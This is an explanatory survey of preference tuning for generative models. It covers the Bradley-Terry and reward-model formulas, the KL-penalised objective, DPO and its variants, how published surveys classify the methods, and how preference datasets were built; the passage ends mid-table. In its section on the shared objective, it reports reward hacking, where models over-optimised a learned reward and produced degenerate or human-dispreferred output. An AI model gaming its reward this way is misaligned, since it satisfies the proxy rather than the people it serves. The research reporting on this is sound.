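# Preference tuning for deep generative models: the methods, how they relate, and what they achieve

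## What is preference tuning?

Preference tuning is a stage in training generative AI models, which produce text, images, video or sound. A judge compares two outputs for the same request and picks the better one, and the training then makes outputs like it more likely. The judges may be paid workers, ordinary users or other AI models. Researchers first tried the technique on simulated robots and video games. Chat assistants later made it famous, and developers now also apply it to image, video and speech generators. Preference tuning is part of alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. People often use the two terms interchangeably. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of the field, does so too, but notes that preference learning is strictly only one of several approaches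 to alignment.

### A generative model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

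Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described a language model as a "probabilistic policy" in this sense, and the term has remained in use. Preference tuning adjusts the policy to make better answers more probable and worse ones less probable.

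Most image and video generators are instead diffusion or flow models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and uses a neural network to estimate and remove a little of it at each of many small steps, until a picture is left. In a flow model, the network predicts the direction in which each value should move, and the model follows those directions from noise to image. Such a generator is still a policy, because the prompt determines how likely each possible image is, and each step can be treated as an action. But the probability of the finished image has no easily computed formula like the product above (in a diffusion model, a great many noisy paths lead to the same picture), so methods that rely on that formula need adapting.

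### Why imitation is not enough

In pre-training, its first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so no one has to label anything. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls this self-supervised learning. The resulting "base" model has learned a lot but is awkward to use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and stray bits of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training stages added, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

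The first repair is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. People, or stronger models, write good responses to a range of prompts, and the training raises the probability of each token in them by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over the examples. This is the pre-training loss again, on better-chosen text and usually with the prompt's own tokens left out. It teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing it.

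Training a model to imitate examples does not target quality well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives several reasons. The loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from minor ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing every example, including careless ones. Finally, the model always continues human-written text during training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead it into situations it was never trained on.

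Comparisons avoid some of these problems. A judge compares whole responses, so the training signal applies to the whole response rather than to how well each token matches a demonstration. Lambert points out that the rejected response also shows the model what to avoid, which SFT never does. A more basic advantage is that people can often recognize good work that they couldn't produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which no person can easily steer through a demonstration. It also applies to writing, since people can often tell a good poem from a bad one without being able to write a good one.

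Preference tuning usually comes third, after pre-training and SFT, because a model that cannot yet answer questions gives judges few outputs worth comparing.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$ and two outputs, the chosen one $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "loser"). Labelers choose between outputs instead of scoring them out of ten because scores can be inconsistent. When Ziegler and colleagues tried scoring in an early version of their work, good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's outputs changed during training.

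To learn from pairs, one needs a theory of how judgments come about. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each output has a hidden score $s$, and that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

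The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If two outputs have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first output 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap in points between two players predicting how often one beats the other.

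This is a fairly strong assumption about people. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time, because the differences add up. The model cannot represent circular tastes, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also implies that judges almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

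No one observes the scores, so a second network has to estimate them. This is the reward model, $r_\phi(x,y)$, with its own parameters $\phi$. The usual way to build one is to take a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the first output and 1.31 if the judge chose the second. In the second case the training also pushes the two scores nearly three times as hard (0.73 against 0.27), so surprising judgments move the reward model most.

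The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Practitioners set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged zero.

### The objective most methods share

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to score as highly as possible. Done without restraint, this goes wrong, because the reward model is an estimate fitted to a limited range of outputs. Most methods therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT, and charge the policy for moving away from it. This copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the objective is

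$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over outputs that the policy produces. The penalty in effect subtracts $\beta$ times this log ratio from each output's reward. If an answer is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1, its reward falls by about 0.3.

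Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A simple example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, and the reference model picks each half the time. The best policy under the objective can be computed exactly, and this solution is the starting point of direct preference optimization. When $\beta$ is 10, the best policy picks the first answer 52% of the time, so training has almost no effect. It picks that answer 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1.

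That last result would be fine if the reward measured true quality. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test where an automatic classifier rewarded positive sentiment, the model wrote strings like "easily easily easily!" instead of sentences. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different values of $\beta$ and had people judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, even as the reward model predicted further gains. At the strongest optimization, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, or reward hacking.

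The right value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the distance fixed. For one task they chose a distance of 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). On 24-token continuations, that means the policy made its own typical output about 22,000 times as likely as the starting model did, a factor of about 1.5 per token.

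### The boundary with checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can score the output without a judge. It can run unit tests on code, or compare the final number in a math solution with the known answer, and return a reward of 1 or 0. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It differs from preference tuning in where the reward comes from, but it can use the same algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several outputs for one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a small example in nanochat, an open teaching project whose optional last stage runs a simplified GRPO on school math problems, without a learned reward model or preference data.

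Preference tuning differs from training with a verifier in that its reward represents somebody's preference rather than correctness. The verifier can be a program, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that it may also be a model, such as one that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Where correctness can be checked, it is the better target, because a learned reward model is an approximation and a policy can exploit its errors. But open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) acknowledges.

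Developers combine preference tuning with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tülu 3 (Lambert et al., 2024) was trained with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs, then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that popularized RLVR, was trained on both preference-based and verifiable rewards in its final stage. According to Lambert, most of the innovation now happens in RLVR and reasoning training, which build heavily on the infrastructure of preference tuning.

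### Origins, 2017 to 2020

Researchers had trained simple agents on human ratings for years before Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Human judges compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The team trained a reward model on these choices while training the agent to maximize the reward that model predicted. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behavior whose reward is hard to write by hand. On eight standard robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons came close to matching training on the true reward. But when the team gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long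 rallies.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and added the KL penalty, which earlier work on music and dialogue had used. Their labelers picked the best of four continuations. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the model's style. People preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 labels, the models were copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, and the team called them "smart copiers". Labelers still preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The team took this as a warning, because they suspected labelers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. A second warning came from a coding bug that flipped the sign of both the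 reward and the penalty. Overnight, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate lowest.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization with larger models, closer supervision of labelers and about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, while they preferred those of an SFT model ten times its size only 43% of the time. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between tuned and SFT models at 6.7 billion parameters. The team also could not afford the fairest control, an SFT model trained on an equal quantity of new, high-quality demonstrations. The experiment therefore showed that preference tuning beats imitating the summaries Reddit users happened to write, but not that it beats imitation in general. OpenAI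 built on this result in 2022, when it applied the same sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning to general instructions in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

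## Which surveys exist, and how do they sort the methods?

There are dozens of named preference-tuning methods, and many differ from a similar method by a single term in a formula. Several research groups have written surveys that classify them. The surveys cover many of the same methods but use different distinctions to define their categories, so what a reader learns about a method depends a lot on which survey they read.

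Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is a useful example for comparing how the surveys sort methods. Most methods need preference pairs, which can be scarce and expensive, but KTO learns from single outputs marked as good or bad. A good classification should make that difference easy to find.

### What each survey sorts by

Winata and colleagues, whose survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in April 2025, have the widest scope. They sort methods by four properties:

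- **Sampling:** whether the method gathers new outputs during training (online) or uses a fixed dataset (offline), with a further division into on-policy and off-policy.
- **Modality:** text, speech, vision, "kinesthetic" (movement) or other.
- **Language:** English, non-English or multilingual.
- **Reward granularity:** whether the reward applies to a whole output or to single tokens.

Their main table has a row of ticks and crosses for each of 54 methods. Most of the ticks fall in the same few columns. Only four methods are ticked for languages other than English, and only two for token-level rewards. KTO has the same row as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so a reader can't tell from the table that KTO doesn't need pairs. 14 of the 21 offline methods share that row.

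Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, cover less ground in more detail. They deal only with DPO and its descendants, almost entirely for language models, and take their four headings from the parts of the DPO loss. "Data strategy" concerns the judgments: how noisy they are, whether they rate one output, compare two or rank several, and how much text each one applies to. "Learning framework" includes whether the data are fixed, fresh or specially selected for labeling. "Constraint mechanism" is whatever holds the policy near its starting point, and "model property" covers side effects such as long-winded answers. KTO appears under "point-wise feedback", which tells the reader what data it needs. Their scale of granularity is also finer, with tokens, reasoning steps, "sentences" and conversational turns. (By "sentence-level" they mean the complete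 response.)

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, January 2026) proposes a theory that unifies preference tuning methods for language models. It reduces each method to three choices: a preference model, which is a theory of how judgments arise; a form of regularization, which limits drift from the reference model; and a source of data. Most methods assume the Bradley-Terry preference model, but KTO draws on prospect theory, a psychological account in which losses weigh more heavily than gains.

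*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (August 2026) sorts methods first by the form of feedback they use. Ordinal feedback ranks outputs, cardinal feedback rates them, and linguistic feedback comments on them or rewrites them. The survey then divides each group by whether the methods use a reward model, and places KTO under cardinal feedback without one. This arrangement shows mismatches that a list of algorithms would not. For example, developers may collect judgments on every step of a model's reasoning but test only whether the final answer is right.

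The same survey includes an experiment on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators gave each pair of answers a preference, a score and written comments. One annotator's preference carried most of the information needed to predict the majority preference, partly because the majority is calculated from those same votes. Scores and comments added little. The comments were more useful for predicting how strongly the annotator preferred one answer, adding about 0.89 bits of information to the preference alone.

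Image generators have their own surveys. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same online-offline division as Winata and colleagues. It also sorts methods by whether the feedback comes from people or AI, and by whether they change the image model or only the text prompt. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods along five axes, including whether a method treats safety as an explicit constraint or as just another preference. The other surveys' main schemes for image models don't include that axis.

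The fastest-growing branch is group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for generators of images, video, speech and 3D objects. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers on it since mid-2025. The survey groups them first by the technical problem each addresses, such as how to divide credit among the many steps that produce an image, and then by task.

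| Survey | Date | Scope | Sorts by | Leaves out or treats briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | February 2025 | Diffusion models for making and editing images | Sampling, training strategy, task, source of feedback, what the method modifies | Text and speech generation |
| Liu and colleagues (on DPO) | March 2025 | DPO and its variants for language models | Data strategy, learning framework, constraint, model property | Image and speech generation; reinforcement learning, beyond an introduction |
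| Winata and colleagues | April 2025 | Language, speech and vision | Sampling, modality, language, reward granularity | Type of feedback and use of a reference model, as categories; the later work on GRPO for images |
| Raheja and Pochhi | January 2026 | Language models | Preference model, regularization, data | Images and speech |
| Liu and colleagues (on GRPO) | March 2026 | GRPO for images, video, speech and 3D | Technical problem, then task | Methods outside the GRPO family |
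| Lamba and colleagues | May 2026 | Text-to-image diffusion models | Feedback source, signal, optimization, over-optimization, safety | Speech; language models, except in passing |
| *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* | August 2026 | Language models, mainly in English | Form of feedback, then use of a reward model | Images and other media, except in a short passage |

### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

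The surveys most often divide the methods into online and offline, but they use this division loosely. It is often confused with the division into on-policy and off-policy methods.

An offline method trains only on a dataset that is complete before training starts, while an online method keeps collecting new outputs and judgments as it trains.

The terms on-policy and off-policy describe which model generated the outputs used for training. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy just before its $k$-th update, and $\mu_k$ the distribution that produced the outputs used in that update. The update is on-policy if $\mu_k = \pi_k$ and off-policy otherwise, so the label strictly applies to individual updates rather than whole methods.

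All four combinations can occur:

- **Offline and off-policy:** DPO on a public dataset of answers from other models.
- **Offline and on-policy:** the first update of DPO, if the developers sampled the dataset from the very model they are about to train. After that update the policy has moved, and the rest of the run is off-policy.
- **Online and on-policy:** online AI feedback (OAIF), which samples two answers from the current model, asks another language model to choose, and updates the policy at once.
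- **Online and off-policy:** any method that collects fresh outputs but uses each batch for several updates, as proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually does.

PPO and GRPO account for the gap between the current policy and the slightly older version that generated the outputs. They divide an output's probability under the current policy by its probability under the older version. Winata and colleagues give this ratio correctly for GRPO. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of GRPO, put the reference model's probability in the denominator instead, which would be right only if the reference model had generated the outputs.

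Winata and colleagues define on-policy and off-policy only for online reinforcement learning. They describe offline data as human "demonstrations", although DPO and most related methods train on comparisons, often between two model outputs. Raheja and Pochhi treat "online" and "on-policy" as synonyms, and Liu and colleagues write that online DPO ensures on-policy learning.

This matters because the data determine what a method can learn. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues about coverage, meaning how well the data represent the outputs a policy might produce. To be sure of reaching the best policy, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every policy they might arrive at, while online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best one. An answer missing from a fixed dataset contributes nothing to training, but an online method may generate that answer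 and have it judged. This can happen even when the data come from a version of the model that is a few updates old, so being online and being strictly on-policy are separate advantages.

### A test case: iterative DPO

Iterative DPO works in rounds. The current model generates answers, a judge turns them into preference pairs, and DPO trains the model on those pairs. The updated model then generates the answers for the next round.

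By the definitions above, iterative DPO is online, because outputs and judgments keep arriving. It starts each round on-policy and becomes more off-policy until the next round begins. If a round has 12,800 pairs and each update uses 128 of them, the policy goes through 100 updates before it generates new answers, so the hundredth update uses answers from the policy as it was 99 updates earlier.

The surveys are less definite. Winata and colleagues list it as online in their table but call it a "hybrid method" in the text, because it combines offline learning in the loss with online sampling. They add that if each round shrinks to a single batch, it is essentially OAIF, except perhaps in its choice of reference model. Raheja and Pochhi put it under hybrid approaches but describe it as turning offline DPO into an online algorithm.

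Winata and colleagues give the same loss formula for OAIF and ordinary DPO, but average it over pairs from different sources. Whether a run is online or offline depends on where its pairs come from. This suggests that the DPO loss is not itself offline, although the term "hybrid" implies that it is.

A description of a method is therefore more informative if it separately states the loss, which model generated the outputs, how often new outputs are generated, and the reference model. For example, some versions of iterative DPO keep the original SFT model as the reference throughout, while others replace it with the latest policy after each round.

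HyPO, which Raheja and Pochhi also describe, is a better candidate for the name "hybrid". It applies the DPO loss to a fixed set of pairs and computes the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. Each update uses both kinds of data, so neither label fits the whole method.

Surveys also classify other methods differently. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) takes candidate answers from the SFT model and uses a reward model to select a set resembling what the best policy would produce. Winata and colleagues classify it as offline, while Liu and colleagues classify it as online. Offline is the better label because every candidate comes from a fixed model. Winata and colleagues classify PRDP, a method for image generators, as online, but Wu and colleagues classify it as offline. Its formula supports the online label, because it samples both images from the model being trained.

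### Disputes between the surveys

Liu and colleagues are the most openly critical of previous surveys. They fault Winata and colleagues, along with an earlier survey by Gao and colleagues, for "overlooking technical distinctions" within broad categories. They object that Wang and colleagues put reinforcement learning and optimization under separate headings, although reinforcement learning involves optimization. They also argue that a DPO survey by Xiao and colleagues, which arranges papers by research question, breaks up the connections between methods.

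The criticism of Winata and colleagues is fair to their table, as its 14 identical rows show, but less fair to their text, which gives the motivation and formula of each major DPO variant. The complaint about overlap also applies to the critics' own scheme, which lists Curri-DPO and sDPO, two methods that train on easier pairs before harder ones, under data strategy, learning framework and constraint mechanism. The scheme's four headings therefore work better as tags than as mutually exclusive categories.

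Raheja and Pochhi make a bolder claim, that six methods are special cases of one objective, which they call ΨPO: DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO), KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO. Their formula uses the implicit reward $\hat r$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of an output:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

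Setting the function $f(z)$ to $-\log\sigma(z)$ gives the DPO loss, $(z-1)^2$ gives the IPO loss, and $\max(0, 1-z)$ gives a normalized version of the loss from SLiC-HF, another method that learns from pairs.

Their theorem covers only two of the six methods. The other four do not fit the formula as written. KTO does not use pairs, so it has no difference to compute. SimPO and ORPO use no reference model, so they have no implicit reward in this sense. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm with a different kind of objective.

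The name is also wrong. Winata and colleagues attribute this formula to a method called generalized preference optimization (GPO). The original ΨPO, by Azar and colleagues, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability that a judge prefers the policy's output $y$ to a comparison output $y'$. In ΨPO the adjustable function acts on that probability, while in GPO it acts on the gap between implicit rewards. The two objectives overlap in some cases, but a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

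Raheja and Pochhi also say that their three axes predict how training will fail, but they contradict themselves on mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety. In their introduction they attribute it to KL penalties that are too strong, while in their table of failures they attribute it to regularization that is too weak and recommend a stronger penalty.

### Errors in the labels

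Readers often use a survey's main table as an index, so a misplaced tick can make them miss a method they are looking for. The table by Winata and colleagues has several problems of this kind.

The most serious error is that the table lists DLPO, a method for tuning text-to-speech diffusion models, under vision and not under speech. No other method has a tick under speech, so someone who filters the table for speech will find nothing, even though the survey has "speech" in its title and its text describes DLPO correctly.

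Winata and colleagues list RLHF-V, which aims to stop models that read images from inventing details, among the online methods and introduce it as a variant of PPO. Two paragraphs later, they explain that it collects human corrections to segments of an answer and applies "dense direct preference optimization" to them. By that description, RLHF-V is an offline relative of DPO. The granularity column also fits it poorly, because the only options are whole outputs and tokens, while RLHF-V uses segments. The entries for DLPO and RLHF-V are the same in the preprint and the journal version.

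RRHF, which trains a model to rank answers as people or a reward model would, is a similar case. The table lists it as online, but according to the text, it gathers its answers before training, from the model itself, other models and human writers, which would make it offline. Liu and colleagues cite it under offline learning.

Two algorithms share the name P3O. One is pairwise proximal policy optimization, designed for language models. The other is policy-on policy-off policy optimization, an older reinforcement learning method that mixes fresh data with stored data. Winata and colleagues list both, but their description of the pairwise method actually describes the older one, including its use of "effective sample size" to decide how far to trust old data. They never explain in their methods chapters what the pairwise algorithm does with pairs.

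CPO has a similar problem. The table credits it to Guo and colleagues, but the text credits contrastive preference optimization to Xu and colleagues. The table's citation probably belongs to controllable preference optimization, which *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* attributes to a paper by Guo and colleagues from the same year.

Such collisions are common, and Liu and colleagues use the initials CPO for three methods without comment. The safest way to look up a method is by its full name and authors. These are some of the initials most likely to mislead:

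| Initials | One meaning | Other meanings in the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | Pairwise reinforcement learning for language models | A general method that mixes on-policy and off-policy updates |
| CPO | Contrastive: drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term | Learning preferences between reasoning steps; putting the desired scores into the prompt |
| GRPO | Group relative: compares several outputs for one prompt | Minimizing the loss for the worst-served group of people |
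| SPO | Optimizing one kind of preference after another | Rewarding outputs for beating the policy's other samples; adding a KL penalty over the model's whole output distribution |
| IPO | Identity: replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one | An online, DPO-based method for visual generators |

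## What preference data are used, and what do they leave out?

Nearly all the algorithms in the surveys start from preference pairs. A pair doesn't record how much better the preferred output was, why it was better or who judged it. Judges can supply more information than a pair records, and some methods can use it.

### Forms of feedback

| Form | What the judge provides | Methods that can use it |
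|---|---|---|
| Pair | Which of two outputs is better, sometimes with a strength | Bradley-Terry reward models followed by reinforcement learning; DPO and most of its variants |
| Ranking | An order for three or more outputs | Losses defined on whole lists; any pairwise method, after splitting the list into pairs |
| Rating | A score for each output, overall or by aspect | Reward models that predict the score; pairwise methods, after conversion |
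| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on a single output | KTO |
| Edit | A corrected version of the output | SFT on the correction; pairwise methods, with the correction as the chosen output |
| Critique | Comments in ordinary language | SFT on answers rewritten to meet the comments; reward models that write a critique before scoring |

Developers often convert the richer forms into pairs. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and two ratings yield one pair unless they tie. In his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert notes that Anthropic's early labelers marked preferences on an eight-point scale, which training reduced to a binary choice. He also points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative, so both answers in a pair may be wrong. Developers can also create pairs without a judge. To teach a model to follow instructions exactly, they can generate one poem with the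 instruction "start each sentence with the letter g" and one without it, and label the first as chosen.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared several forms of preference data fairly by having annotators both rate and compare the same answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, a difference the ratings did not record. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each form and tested how often they scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on which answer won scored 91.5, or 92.7 when the loss for each pair was multiplied by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3). Training the ratings model further on the strength-weighted pairs raised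 its score to 93.7, higher than either kind of data achieved alone.

Training a model to write out the annotators' justification before choosing did not improve its score, which was 88.1, compared with 90.0 for the same design without the writing.

### How three text datasets were made

For Anthropic's **HH-RLHF** ("helpful and harmless") dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers choose between two responses from a model, and retrained their models about once a week on the new judgments (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). The workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for harmlessness they wrote prompts intended to draw out harmful answers (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). The helpfulness part has 118,263 comparisons.

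**UltraFeedback** used GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers to rate answers. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read the four answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for every score. This produced 255,864 scored answers and 340,025 pairs. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* and *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) both mistakenly list these ratings as human.

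**HelpSteer**, a series from NVIDIA, returned to human annotators but paid several people to judge each pair. HelpSteer2-Preference has 7,118 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) expanded this to 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The annotators for science questions had relevant degrees, those for code had worked as software engineers, and those for the 13 languages other than English were fluent in them. None of the annotators was allowed to use a language model to help.

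More careful labeling seems to produce better reward models. Reward models with 70 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, where guessing scores 50%. Models of the same size trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%.

Labelers reward what they are instructed to reward. HelpSteer3 labelers were instructed to look for well-commented code in a standard style, and a reward model trained on the code portion alone got only 54.8% on a coding test scored solely on correctness. Answer length also affects reward models' preferences. The model trained on the English portions preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but to a long incorrect one only 59.8% of the time. For the model trained on the multilingual portion, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The multilingual annotators were supplied by a different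 company and also gave milder judgments.

### AI judges

Human labels are slow and expensive. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000 and delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, and says much of the earliest data may be unusable. An AI judge can label a dataset as soon as the answers exist and relabel it if the criteria change. Developers can also split the work between humans and AI. *Constitutional AI* used human judgments for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness.

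GPT-4's labels are good enough to train on. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on these alone agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time on average across four human-labeled datasets. Adding human data raised the average to 71.0%.

The judge's faults also end up in the data. GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers higher, along with those of models trained to imitate it, so a policy tuned on its labels learns partly to sound like GPT-4. The order of the answers also affects AI judges' choices. HelpSteer2 cites position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude models of 2023. Its human annotators favored the second answer by only 5.1 percentage points, and some of that may be because stronger models had written more of the second answers. Finally, a single judge makes the same mistakes throughout a dataset, whereas the errors of many annotators partly cancel out. Training can't distinguish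 a consistent error from a real preference, so the policy learns both.

### Is the binary choice really enough?

The survey of complex feedback comes close to concluding that, for broad alignment, one vote per pair captures nearly everything, which would make other forms of feedback hardly worth collecting. In its HelpSteer3 experiment, scores and comments added little to one annotator's vote for predicting the majority vote.

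Much of this follows from the choice of target, because the majority includes the vote used to predict it. If three annotators each choose by tossing a coin, any one of them still matches the majority three times out of four, so one vote carries 0.19 of a possible 1 bit of information about a majority that is random. If all three always agree, one vote carries the full bit, and scores and comments can add nothing. HelpSteer3 is closer to the second case because it excludes the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. A better target would be the votes of the *other* annotators, or something other than votes, such as whether an answer contains an error.

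The survey's method of measurement also favors votes over comments. The survey turned each comment into 384 numbers with a small, frozen language model and fed them to a logistic regression. That regression may miss much of what a comment means, but it can use a single yes-or-no vote perfectly. The survey argues instead that any weakness in the method affects all forms of feedback in the same direction.

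In their better result, the comments provided 0.89 bits of information about the strength of the annotator's own preference, compared with the 1.58 bits that three equally common strengths would contain. Some of that information may just repeat the score, as when an annotator writes "slightly better". According to the survey, the value of feedback depends on the objective. Its result supports using pairs to learn a general preference, but provides little evidence about whether comments would help a model find the faulty step in a proof.

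### Changing the data and keeping the algorithm

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, tested how much the dataset matters by running DPO with the same settings on five public datasets. They started from two models given identical SFT and averaged scores across 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math, code and instruction-following. They then built a sixth dataset, UltraMix, from the best parts of the five.

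| Training data | Size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix (a dataset named after a method) | 44,218 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 |
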